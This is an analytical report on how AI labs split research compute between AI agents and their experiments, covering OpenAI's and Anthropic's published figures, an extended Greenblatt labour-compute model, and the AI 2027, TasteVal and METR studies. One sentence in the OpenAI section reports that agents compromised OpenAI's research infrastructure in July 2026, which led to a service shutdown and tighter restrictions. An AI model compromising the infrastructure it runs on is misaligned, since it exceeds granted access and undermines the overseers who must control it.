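A newspaper could truthfully report either that agents submitted 84 percent of this lab's experiments or that agents working alone used 2 percent of the chip-hours that went to experiments.

The best rule for the main figure, which gives 35 percent, counts a run as agent-launched if an agent, or a script the agent started, submitted it. A restart keeps the label of the original job. A lab can apply this rule using labels and logs, without judging whose idea each experiment was. A hardware fault also can't change the result much under this rule, whereas under the broadest rule one crash could add more than 20 percentage points.

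The main weakness of this rule is that it treats an agent that types a command the same as one that plans a research project. The lab should therefore add a second label for who designed each experiment and publish the 20 percent as well. The second label is harder to apply. If a researcher asks whether smaller adjustments help and leaves the agent to choose the sizes, reasonable people could disagree about who designed the test. The simplest answer is to credit whoever chose the question. The second label would also expose a lab that had asked its staff to submit the agents' experiments by hand, because those jobs would still count as designed by agents.

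### What OpenAI already tracks

OpenAI has published figures that require most of the same record-keeping. One chart shows the chips allocated to reinforcement learning in July and August 2026, divided by class of model. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. OpenAI could also tell what many of the remaining jobs were for, and it reports that most of the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models between July 20 and August 6 went to runs that tested the safety and security improvements.

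The same chart shows the shift of chips away from Astra after the restrictions of August 7. The 59.2 percent fall in the Astra-class allocation, about 85 percent of which other classes took up, raised the allocation to those classes by 17.2 percent. OpenAI didn't state how many chips each class had, but these percentages are enough to work out their relative sizes. If Astra-class models had a chips and the others had b before the change, then:

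0.172 × b ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × a

so b is about 2.9 times a. Astra-class models therefore had about 25 percent of the chips in the chart before August 7 and about 11 percent a week later, while the total fell by about 2 percent.

A chart of agent-launched runs would need the same records, plus a label for who requested each job. That label would be harder to get right, because a job's own files show which model it trains but not who asked for it. OpenAI can evidently trace an agent back to the person at the start of a chain of agents, since its count of how many agents a researcher has running at once includes those started by other agents. It would need to extend that tracing to the jobs the agents submit.

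OpenAI also counts experiments per active experimenter, and in August 2026 the number was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown a great deal. Researchers with twice as many chips could run twice as many experiments without any help from agents. OpenAI has not said whether people or agents submitted the experiments, so it is unclear from this count whether Codex or the added compute contributed more to the increase.

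The count may since have stopped rising. OpenAI published a second set of measurements on November 18, including one of research experiments. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, Grendel1209 (2026) reads OpenAI's charts as showing that experiments per researcher had almost levelled out while token use had grown by about 900 percent since July. If this reading is right, there are several possible explanations. For example, researchers might have no spare chips for more experiments, or they might be using agents mainly for work that doesn't start any.

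The count could also stay flat despite a large change in who launches the experiments. If each researcher's total stayed at 100 a month while the number submitted by agents rose from 20 to 80, the chart would not change. The experiments could also have grown larger. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by publishing the chip-hours its experiments use, broken down by whether a researcher or an agent launched them.

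## Anthropic's published share for one week of July 2026

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published estimates of how it used its AI research compute between July 13 and July 20. Safety research took about 6 percent. Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. It may be the share that went to "AI-driven" research or a second figure for safety.

Anthropic published the estimates days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes three measurements meant to help with such a slowdown: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and where the compute goes. Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. According to EconoTimes,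 Anthropic discussed two ways to use such figures in a slowdown: labs could reserve some compute for safety work or limit the share available to AI research agents.

### Two accounts of the 12 percent

EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development accounted for about 12 percent of Anthropic's AI research compute. If the report is correct, this figure is one measure of the agents' share.

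The Chinese technology news site IT之家 interprets Anthropic's published share differently. According to its article *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), safety research took about 6 percent of all AI research compute and about 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research alone. If so, both numbers are safety research's share of compute, and neither measures how much of Anthropic's research was AI-driven.

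If Anthropic had 1,000 research chips, 120 of them did AI-driven research by EconoTimes's account. By IT之家's account, AI-driven work could have used 200, including 24 for safety. Safety research would have used 60 chips in total, so the other 36 would be among the 800 chips doing research that was not AI-driven.

The IT之家 account is more likely to be right. It appeared within a day of the announcement and includes Anthropic's caveats about the compute figures, all of which concern safety. The EconoTimes article is a few short paragraphs from late October. The IT之家 version is also plausible because Anthropic says that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share should rise when the count excludes large training runs led by people. The best argument for the EconoTimes version is that a lab considering a limit on its agents' compute would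 want to know how much they use.

The IT之家 version still puts a ceiling on the AI-driven share. Let s be the fraction of research compute that went to AI-driven research. Safety took 12 percent of that fraction, which can't be more than the 6 percent that safety took overall:

0.12 × s ≤ 0.06, so s ≤ 0.5

AI-driven research therefore took at most half of the research compute, or at most about 57 percent allowing for rounding. This assumes that both percentages are based on the same definition of safety and the same pool of compute. The table shows what different values of s would mean for the rest of the research.

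| AI-driven share of research compute | Safety's share of the AI-driven part | Safety's share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 12% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 12% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 12% | 0% |

The bottom row is very unlikely because it would mean that people led no safety research that week. But any of the other rows is possible, so the published figures leave a wide range of possible values.

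### What "AI-driven" could include

Neither account defines "AI-driven" or explains how Anthropic sorted its jobs. The term could cover only the compute that runs the agents, which would make the figure an agent inference share. It could also include the experiments the agents launch, which would make the figure an agent-directed share. Or it could cover all the compute used by projects that AI leads, whoever submitted the jobs. Anthropic's automation index classifies work by how far AI leads it, and the compute estimate may use a similar idea.

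On the EconoTimes account, the two main definitions would lead to quite different conclusions about Anthropic:

| If "AI-driven" means | Agent inference share | Agent-directed share |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents only | 12% | 12% or more |
| Running the agents and their experiments | under 12% | 12% |

Under the broader definition, 88 percent of research compute would have gone to work that agents neither did nor started. This is possible if people submitted the largest training runs, since a few of them can use most of a lab's chips. A share that high would be surprising if agents used compute to run and also submitted most of Anthropic's ordinary experiments, unless those experiments were small.

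The total is almost as unclear. "AI research and development compute" presumably leaves out the chips that serve customers, but neither account explains how to count idle chips or chips that switch between customers and experiments. It is also unclear whether a model's attempts during reinforcement learning count as AI-driven, and the answer could change the share several-fold. Neither account gives the unit, so the percentages could be of operations, chip-hours or dollars.

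### The 6 percent for safety

The safety figure is easier to interpret because IT之家 reports more about how Anthropic counted it. Anthropic excluded work that made models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, the programs that check for misuse. It therefore calls the estimate conservative.

Leaving out mixed work is strict but reasonable, because a lab could otherwise describe much of its ordinary research as safety work. Dean and Larsen propose the same rule, counting compute as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even when it also makes AI safer.

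Including the missing classifiers could change Anthropic's figure a lot. In Dean and Larsen's invented public report, research that doesn't make AI more capable uses about 6 percent of research compute, which is similar to Anthropic's figure. Adding the classifiers to both safety and the total would raise that share to 11 percent. Anthropic's classifiers could use more or less compute than the ones in the invented report.

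Anthropic also warns that compute is a poor measure of the effort that goes into safety. A team that spends a month reading a model's answers for signs of deception may use very few chips, while one pretraining run can occupy thousands for the same month. The 6 percent is a rough measure of how much scarce compute safety research received, which is useful if safety researchers are waiting for chips, but we can't infer from it what fraction of Anthropic's researchers work on safety.

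### Converting to a share of all compute

If research takes about two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending, 12 percent of research compute is about 8 percent of all compute, and the 6 percent used for safety is about 4 percent. Two thirds is a rough figure, because Anthropic's accounts imply only that research took more than half.

| Research as a share of all compute | Safety | AI-driven, if it took 12% of research compute | AI-driven, if it took at most 50% |
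|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 3% | 6% | up to 25% |
| Two thirds | 4% | 8% | up to 33% |
| Three quarters | 4.5% | 9% | up to 38% |

The conversion combines figures that aren't directly comparable. The split between research and customers covers the six months that ended two weeks before the July measurement began. It is also measured in dollars, while the July percentages may be shares of chip-hours. Anthropic's accountants and the people who measured its research compute may also have defined research differently.

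Anthropic was also expanding its compute quickly. If most of the new chips served customers, research would have been a smaller share of total compute in July, and 12 percent of research compute could have been closer to 6 percent of all compute than to 8.

### What the share implies for each agent

Dividing compute spending by the number of agents roughly tests whether 12 percent is believable for AI-driven research. Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending, which You puts at nearly $10 billion, is about $109 million a day, and 8 percent of that is $8.7 million.

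Assuming 30,000 agents were running at once, each used about $290 of compute a day, or $12 an hour.

The number can be checked against Anthropic's monitoring figures. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, or about 32 million a day. Spread over 30,000 agents, that would be one decision every 80 seconds per agent, a plausible pace for agents that spend some of their time writing code and some waiting for tests.

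Two earlier examples give an idea of what an agent-hour costs.

| Agents | Compute per agent-hour | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, if 30,000 agents shared $8.7 million a day | $12 | unclear |
| Steinberger's 100 agents, in fast mode | $18 at API prices | inference only |
| Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models | $22 | inference and experiments |

If serving costs a lab 40 percent of the API price, as in the estimate for OpenAI, Steinberger's agents cost about $7 an hour to run, and would have cost less than $2 an hour without fast mode. So $12 an hour is high for inference alone, but a large unreleased model could easily cost that much. It is also plausible for inference and small experiments together, since the project on supervising stronger models spent $22 an hour on both. The cross-check is therefore consistent with either definition of "AI-driven".

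Dividing by decisions avoids assuming a number of agents. At $8.7 million a day and 32 million decisions, each decision would use about 27 cents of compute. Steinberger's bill came to 17 cents per request at API prices, or about 7 cents at the assumed cost of serving. The gap makes it somewhat more likely that the 12 percent, if it is a share for AI-driven research at all, includes the experiments agents launch. But a decision is not quite the same as a request. Anthropic may also have analysed only part of what its agents did that month, in which case the true cost per decision was lower.

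Several errors could make the $290 too high:

- Anthropic's spending was rising, so a day in mid-July probably cost less than the average day of the quarter. If the July bill was $2.5 billion, the result falls to about $215.
- The company's "compute and infrastructure" spending may include storage, networking and other costs that have little to do with agents.
- If the agents ran mostly on chips from cheaper long-term contracts, their share of the spending would be smaller than their share of the chip-hours.

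Other factors could make the per-agent estimate too low. Some of the 30,000 agents may have been working for lawyers, recruiters or product teams, which would leave fewer research agents to share the same compute. If 30,000 was the peak and the average was 20,000, each agent would have used about $435 of compute a day. The 30,000 count is also from August, so if agent use grew after the July week, there may have been far fewer agents that week.

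In IT之家's account, the 12 percent refers to safety, so it can't be used in this calculation. The only available figure is the ceiling of half of research compute, which would be about $36 million a day, or $1,200 for each of the 30,000 agents. That is much more than any of the examples suggest for inference, so the agents probably used far less than the ceiling. Even on the broad definition, they would have had to launch some very large experiments to reach it.

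The share can also be estimated from the cost per agent, without using the 12 percent. If 30,000 agents each cost $7 an hour, like Steinberger's, they would use about $5 million of compute a day. That is 4.6 percent of all Anthropic's compute, or 7 percent of its research compute. At the price without fast mode, they would use less than 2 percent of research compute. Anthropic's agents may use larger models than Steinberger's did, but these results suggest that an inference share of 12 percent would be somewhat high for mid-2026.

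### What one week can't show

One week of data can't show a trend, and the agents' share of research compute can jump when a large training run starts or stops. Neither account says whether Anthropic was running one between July 13 and July 20.

The safety share could vary in the same way. Safety teams may use many more chips just before a release, when they test the new model, than in an ordinary week. For example, OpenAI's reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went mostly to safety and security tests for a few weeks after its security problem in July. OpenAI would have measured a far larger safety share in those weeks than in the month before.

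Anthropic's automation index rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, and the use of agents at OpenAI was doubling roughly every month. If the compute used by Anthropic's agents was also doubling every month, they were using about four times as much by the time the July figures came out. Anthropic's total compute was growing too, but probably not by nearly as much.

Anthropic expects the figures to change if labs coordinate a slowdown. IT之家 reports that the company considers the measurements prototypes. Anthropic hopes to keep publishing such data. A series of figures using one method would be far more useful than the first figure alone, even if the method had some of the problems described here, because an error that stays constant from month to month does not hide a trend. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, covering all the compute used in that time.

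### Why OpenAI's figures are not comparable

OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's measure different things. OpenAI's describe how much individual researchers use, at API prices, while Anthropic's are percentages of a total.

Converting one into the other takes several guesses. If Anthropic's agents used $8.7 million a day, the company had 2,000 researchers (the number assumed earlier for OpenAI), and serving again cost 40 percent of the API price, then each researcher's agents would use about $10,900 a day at API prices. The estimated average at OpenAI in mid-August was $3,800. With 4,000 researchers, Anthropic's figure would be $5,400, and with 1,000 it would be $21,800.

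The middle figure per researcher is almost three times OpenAI's, but this may not mean that Anthropic's researchers relied more heavily on agents. OpenAI's figures cover only inference, so the gap would disappear if two thirds of the $8.7 million had paid for experiments that agents launched. If the IT之家 account is right and the 12 percent is a share for safety, the comparison can't be made, because there is no published total for Anthropic's agents to divide among its researchers.

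The percentages are hard to compare for the same reason. The August estimate for OpenAI was 4.4 percent of research compute, well below Anthropic's 12 percent, but it is an agent inference share that depends on an assumed distribution of use, while the Anthropic figure could be an agent-directed share. A fair comparison would require both labs to publish the chip-hours their research agents used in the same week, and to list separately the chip-hours used by experiments those agents launched.

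## How a lab would divide compute between agents and experiments

A chip can't run an agent and an experiment at the same time, so a lab that gives its agents more chips gets more ideas, code and analysis but has fewer chips left for experiments. The best split depends on how much each use adds to progress and how easily one can replace the other. Under some plausible assumptions, the best share of compute for agents stops rising, or even falls, while the agents keep getting better.

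### Greenblatt's formula

Ryan Greenblatt uses a simple model of AI research in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. (Redwood Research is a non-profit that works on AI safety.) The speed of research depends on labour and on the compute available for experiments:

speed of progress = labour<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Each quantity is a multiple of its starting level. Doubling both labour and experiment compute makes a lab's research go twice as fast. Doubling only labour makes it go 1.46 times as fast, and doubling only experiment compute makes it go 1.37 times as fast.

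Labour here means how much faster a lab's staff would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it reported a staff survey suggesting a roughly fourfold productivity gain. Greenblatt doubted that this meant staff were effectively working 4 times as fast, and estimated the true figure at about 1.55. Under the formula, research goes 2.15 times as fast if the figure is 4, and 1.27 times as fast if it is 1.55.

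The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse, somewhat plausible, and he trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. The choice of exponents matters to the dispute over how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from agents and how much from extra compute.

### Letting agents supply part of the labour

Greenblatt's formula doesn't include the chips that agents use. We extend it below so that a lab can run AI labour on compute it could otherwise have used for experiments. Economists have built similar models without working out how a lab would divide compute between the two uses. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) also adds AI labour to human labour, but holds the compute for each use fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli,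 2026) models only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves the division between uses to later research.

The extension needs four quantities:

- B is the compute the lab can divide between agents and experiments.
- H is the labour of its human researchers.
- q is the labour that one unit of compute buys when it runs agents.
- s is the fraction of B that goes to agents.

The lab then has H + qsB of labour and (1 − s)B of experiment compute, so:

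speed of progress = (H + qsB)<sup>0.55</sup> × ((1 − s)B)<sup>0.45</sup>

The best s is the one at which moving a little more compute to agents gains exactly as much from labour as it loses from experiments. Taking the logarithm of the formula and setting its derivative with respect to s to zero gives:

0.55qB ÷ (H + qsB) = 0.45 ÷ (1 − s)

Multiplying out, we get 0.55qB − 0.55qBs = 0.45H + 0.45qBs. The two terms in s add up to qBs, and dividing by qB leaves:

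s = 0.55 − 0.45 × H ÷ (qB)

If this is negative, the best share is zero.

The best share of compute for agents depends only on qB/H, the ratio of the labour agents could supply using all of B to the labour of the staff. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 50,000 chips, and agents running on 50 chips do the work of one researcher. Agents using all the chips could do the work of 1,000 researchers, so qB/H is 1. The best share is then 10 percent, or 5,000 chips, which do the work of 100 researchers. If better agents need only 25 chips to match a researcher, qB/H is 2 and the best share is 32.5 percent.

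| qB/H | Best share for agents | Agents' labour, as a multiple of the staff's | Speed of progress, compared with no agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 50.5% | 5.05 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 54.6% | 54.6 | 6.4 |

The agents' share of compute rises steeply at first and then levels off. When qB/H goes from 1 to 2, the share more than triples, but research speeds up by only about 10 percent. When qB/H goes from 10 to 100, research becomes more than three times as fast and the agents' labour grows more than tenfold, but their share rises by only four percentage points. The last row goes beyond the thirtyfold change for which Greenblatt trusts his formula. A lab whose agents' share has stopped rising could therefore still be automating its research quickly.

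The best share for agents levels off because of the exponents. Once agents do nearly all the work, progress is proportional to s<sup>0.55</sup> × (1 − s)<sup>0.45</sup>, multiplied by a factor that depends on how good the agents are. Better agents raise that factor equally for every split, so the best split stays the same. The limit on the best share is always the exponent on labour. With an exponent of 0.7, the best share would be 40 percent at a qB/H of 1 and 67 percent at 10. With 0.3, it would be zero until qB/H passed 2.3, and 23 percent at 10.

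The agents' share of compute can also rise without the agents improving. If the lab doubles its chips and keeps the same staff, qB/H doubles, just as it would if the agents became twice as good. The researchers then have more chips than they can use well, so it makes sense to use some of the new ones to run more agents.

These percentages are shares of B, which is smaller than research compute because it leaves out the main training runs and several other uses. The hypothetical lab that sorted its chips into ten categories used 6,000 of them to run research agents and 12,000 to run experiments. Its agents therefore used a third of B but only 10 percent of research compute.

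### Where the extension is too generous to agents

Adding agents helps less than speeding up staff by the same factor, because parallel workers duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results. Greenblatt warns that the difference is large for people. If quadrupling the number of workers were only as good as doubling their speed, the exponent on labour would fall by half, to 0.275. The best share of compute for agents would then level off at 0.275 ÷ (0.275 + 0.45), or about 38 percent instead of 55.

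The extension also assumes that the last chip running agents is as useful as the first. We can test this with Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview. If agents had added 55 percent to Anthropic's labour and q were constant, the best share of B for agents would have been about 30 percent. The earlier estimate for OpenAI in August was 4.4 percent of research compute, which would be 18 percent of B if experiments took a fifth of research compute and 8 percent if they took half. The comparison mixes two labs and different months, but it suggests that labs give agents less compute than would be best under the extension.

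A likely reason is that researchers give agents the most suitable work first, so each additional agent helps less than the one before. If the agents' labour grew only with the square root of their compute, the best share of compute to give them for the same 55 percent gain would be 18 percent instead of 30. A shortage of chips for agents probably isn't the reason, at least at OpenAI, which doesn't limit how much its staff use AI.

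For the same reason, real labs began using agents long before the extension would have allocated them any compute. It allocates none until qB/H reaches 0.82, but even a poor agent is worth running for the few jobs it does well.

### When labour can't replace experiments

In Greenblatt's formula, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Researchers can do this to some extent by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. But many ideas that look good in a small test fail in a large one, so extra labour can't replace the large tests.

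The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use about σ percent more labour for each unit of compute. Greenblatt's formula has a σ of 1, so the share of the budget spent on each input stays the same when prices change. The lab spends a larger share on whichever input gets cheaper if σ is above 1, and a smaller share if σ is below 1.

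The extension works with any σ if we replace Greenblatt's formula with a more general one that economists call a CES function. We assume that the two agree when the lab has no agents, so that 1 percent more labour still speeds up research by 0.55 percent at that point. The best share is then:

s = (R − 1) ÷ (R + qB/H), where R = (0.55qB ÷ 0.45H)<sup>σ</sup>

R is the best ratio of labour to experiment compute, each measured as a multiple of its level before agents. As before, a negative result counts as zero.

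| qB/H | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 32.5% | 16% |
| 5 | 95% | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 98% | 50.5% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 54.6% | 9% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 55% | 3% |

With a σ of 0.5, the agents' share of compute peaks at about 20 percent and then falls as agents need less compute to do the same work. To see why it falls, we can ignore human labour and assume that every experiment needs a fixed amount of agent work. A lab might use 20 chips for agents and 80 for the experiments they support. If the same agent work later takes only two chips, the lab can use nearly all of the other 18 for more experiments. The agents' share falls from 20 percent to 2.4 percent, although they do more work than before.

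A σ below 1 also limits how fast research can go without more compute, however good the agents become. Davidson calculates these limits in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, giving labour and compute equal weight. The limit is twice the current speed if σ is 0.5, about 6 times if it is 0.71, and about 100 times if it is 0.87. The economic estimates of σ he cites run from about 0.45 to 0.87, so the limit could be anywhere from less than twice to about 100 times the current speed.

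### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from 2014 to 2024. That gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and compute, so that when wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company uses more compute per employee. The size of that response is σ:

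ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

This version gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and compute easy to substitute.

But experiments large enough to be useful for GPT-2 may be too small to be useful for a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. It divides research compute by the compute used to train the company's models, so the same amount of research compute allows fewer experiments as models grow. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab also runs more experiments.

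The two versions give different results because the price of an operation was falling while the price of a frontier experiment was rising. Suppose that wages stay the same, an operation becomes ten times cheaper and a frontier model needs a hundred times as many operations. An experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier size then costs ten times as much. Over the same period, the companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If we count operations, they shifted spending toward something that got cheaper, as they would if it could replace people. If we count experiments, they spent more on something even though it got more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

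The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Any constant ratio would give the same estimate of σ, because the constant term in the equation absorbs it, but a ratio that changed over the decade would affect the estimate. The assumption is an especially serious problem for the frontier version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The estimate of −0.10 then depends on how headcount changed with wages and chip prices, and the headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

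The frontier version is still worth taking seriously because adding training compute to the equation lowered σ from 2.58 to roughly zero. If raw compute were the right measure, σ should have stayed about the same.

Neither estimate of σ is reliable enough to predict the agents' share. If σ were 2.58, a lab with good agents would run hardly any experiments, while if it were zero, the lab would have almost no use for extra labour unless it also got more chips. The data also end before labs used agents much, and σ may be different for agents because they can read every past experiment and write code in minutes.

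### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about three years. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments. The supplement's detailed figures use 6 percent for the agents. These percentages are shares of all the company's compute, while the last column of the table below shows the agents' share of the compute used for agents and experiments combined.

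| Period | Running the agents | Experiments | Agents as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| 2025 | 3% | 5% | 38% |
| 2026 | 4% | 6% | 40% |
| Early 2027 | 6% | 14% | 30% |
| Mid-2027 | 6% | 21% | 22% |
| Late 2027 | 6% | 35% | 15% |

The last column rises and then falls, as in the extension with a σ of 0.5. Dean gives a corresponding reason, that a higher share for agents would leave the company with plenty of research labour but too few chips for experiments. Six percent also provides a great deal of labour by then. In the scenario it amounts to about a million H100-equivalents, which run 600,000 copies of a model at 430 tokens a second each. Another 600,000 copies should be less useful than the first. With a σ of 1, agents this capable should get close to 55 percent of B, so the forecast makes sense only if labour is a poor substitute for experiments.

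Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and its starting point looks doubtful. He estimates that training runs used 40 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and experiments only 4 percent. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's final training runs used only 7 percent that year. Unreleased models that Dean counts as training may explain some of the gap, but experiments probably used far more than 4 percent. If so, agents' share of the compute used by agents and experiments together was lower than the table shows, and its later fall would be smaller.

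Dean's forecast that the agents themselves would use 4 percent of the leading company's compute in 2026 fits well with the rough estimates given above for OpenAI, which were 2 percent in August and 5 percent in October. A harder test of the forecast is whether growth stops near 6 percent. If the agents' use keeps doubling roughly every month, OpenAI could pass that level before 2027 begins.

The timing also depends on how quickly AI speeds up its own development. *AI 2027* has research going 4 times as fast in early 2027 and 50 times as fast by the third quarter. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI's contribution to AI research isn't yet large enough to keep progress accelerating by itself, though it seems to be growing. On that view, qB/H would rise more slowly than in *AI 2027*, and the best share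 of compute for agents could keep increasing for years.

### The case for giving agents more

The main argument against a low share for agents is that better thinking gets more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second agent wrote and ran the code for every model. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100. Human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

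The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. On these tasks, better research judgement replaced experiments, so a lab with a fixed number of chips could have got the same results with more than half of its experiment compute left over.

Jaffe and Sherburn also made an older model, Opus 5.0, think more between experiments. It then needed about 1.38 times less compute, but the total cost of a run rose by 53 percent. The improvement is uncertain because its range, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no change. When it thought more, the model often wrote down the result it expected and decided in advance when to stop an experiment.

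Good predictions could save even more compute, because a lab can skip experiments whose results it can already predict. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random noise allows. On the current trend, models would close 90 percent of that gap by about 2030.

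These results suggest that labour can substitute for experiments more easily than the *AI 2027* forecast implies, but they don't necessarily mean that a lab should spend a large share of its compute on agents. The cost of thinking about an experiment depends little on how many chips the experiment uses. On Jaffe and Sherburn's figures, the extra thinking cost roughly $140 a run. A 40-hour run on one chip costs $100 at their price of $2.50 an hour, so the thinking would more than double the cost. A run of the same length on 1,000 chips costs $100,000, so the thinking would add about 0.1 percent and be worth buying for even a tiny improvement. A lab can therefore have its agents think at length about its largest experiments and still spend only a small share of its compute on agents.

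The case for giving agents a large share of compute is stronger for small experiments, where an agent's thinking takes about as much compute as the test itself. The case also depends on whether good judgement carries over from small experiments to large ones. The tasks in *TasteVal* had quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the models' advantage in computing roughly halved.

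### How agents' costs divide in practice

In July 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study that counted the cost of both tokens and experiments. The study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

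METR wanted to find each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than the agent. Agents tend to find easy improvements cheaply and then get stuck, while people progress more steadily. Using interviews and an AI model's estimates of how long past improvements took, METR calculated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1 percent improvement in speed.

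It then gave six models up to $10,000 each for API charges and chip time, and let them work for up to five days. Two of the models made no real progress. The best, Opus 4.8, found improvements worth about 1.5 percent and had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, ahead of GPT-5.5 at $2,300. These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human labour. Opus 4.8's horizon is $120 if a 1 percent improvement costs $1,000 of human labour, and $14,400 if it costs $10,000.

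In most runs, experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 percent of the cost and the agents' tokens for the rest. If tokens cost a lab 40 percent of the API price, as assumed earlier for OpenAI, the agents' share would be about 4 to 15 percent instead of 10 to 30 percent.

People divided their costs very differently. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. They had made 25 entries between them, so the chips cost about $240 to $320 per entry. An entry also took about 24 hours of work on average, worth $3,600 at METR's figure of $150 an hour for labor, so chips made up about 6 to 8 percent of the cost. One of the contributors said they were limited by ideas rather than compute.

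If labour and experiments are hard to substitute for each other, this pattern is expected, because replacing expensive people with cheap agents should shift spending toward experiments. But METR thinks its setup was wasteful. The agents always had 32 H100s available, so they had little reason to be selective. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to a few settings. METR expects a better setup would reduce the cost of experiments.

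In *TasteVal*, the share of the cost that went to tokens depended on the setup. API charges averaged $190 a run when Opus 4.8 designed the experiments, and $101 when a single agent both designed and coded them. The 40 hours on one H100 cost at most $100. Tokens therefore made up at least half to two thirds of the total cost at API prices, or about 30 to 40 percent if serving the model costs 40 percent of the API price.

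Much of the difference between the two studies comes from the number of chips the researchers provided, which was one in *TasteVal* and 32 in METR's study. Because they set this number themselves, neither study shows how an agent would have divided compute between its own tokens and experiments. Researchers could test something closer to a lab's decision by giving agents a single budget, charging them the lab's cost for both tokens and chips, and comparing the results of different splits.

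## What the share shows about automation

A rising agents' share is good evidence that a lab is automating its research only if four things are true:

1. Research that people hand to agents uses internal inference.
2. The share depends more on how much work people hand over than on prices or efficiency.
3. The rise is more than the growth of the company.
4. The agents' work advances the research.

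### Inference and delegated work

When a lab hands research to agents, it nearly always uses internal inference. The exceptions are agents that run on another company's model and jobs that an ordinary script can automate.

But the amount of inference depends on how much text the work involves, not on how important it is. High-level planning was a tiny fraction of the output tokens of OpenAI's research agents in August, and it might stay small even if agents did all of it. For example, a research director might decide each quarter which projects get chips. An agent could read 10 million tokens of reports and make that decision for her. On the invented model with 200 billion active parameters, the reading would take about two H100-hours, or about as much compute as 40 of the coding tasks described earlier. An agent would then be making one of the lab's most important decisions, with no visible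 change in the agents' share of compute.

The share is therefore a reasonable guide to how much coding, debugging and monitoring people delegate to AI agents, but a very poor guide to who decides what research to do.

### Prices and efficiency

The agents' share of research compute is the product of two quantities divided by a third:

agents' share = tasks × compute per task ÷ research compute

Only the number of tasks measures delegation, and compute per task can change very fast. The cost of reaching a given score on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML halved about every two months. If compute per task fell at that rate, it would drop to an eighth of its starting level in six months. The table shows what could happen at three labs over six months if their agents started with 10 percent of research compute and each lab doubled its research compute.

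| What changes | Tasks | Compute per task | Agents' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents get cheaper and staff hand over more work | 8 times | one eighth | 5% |
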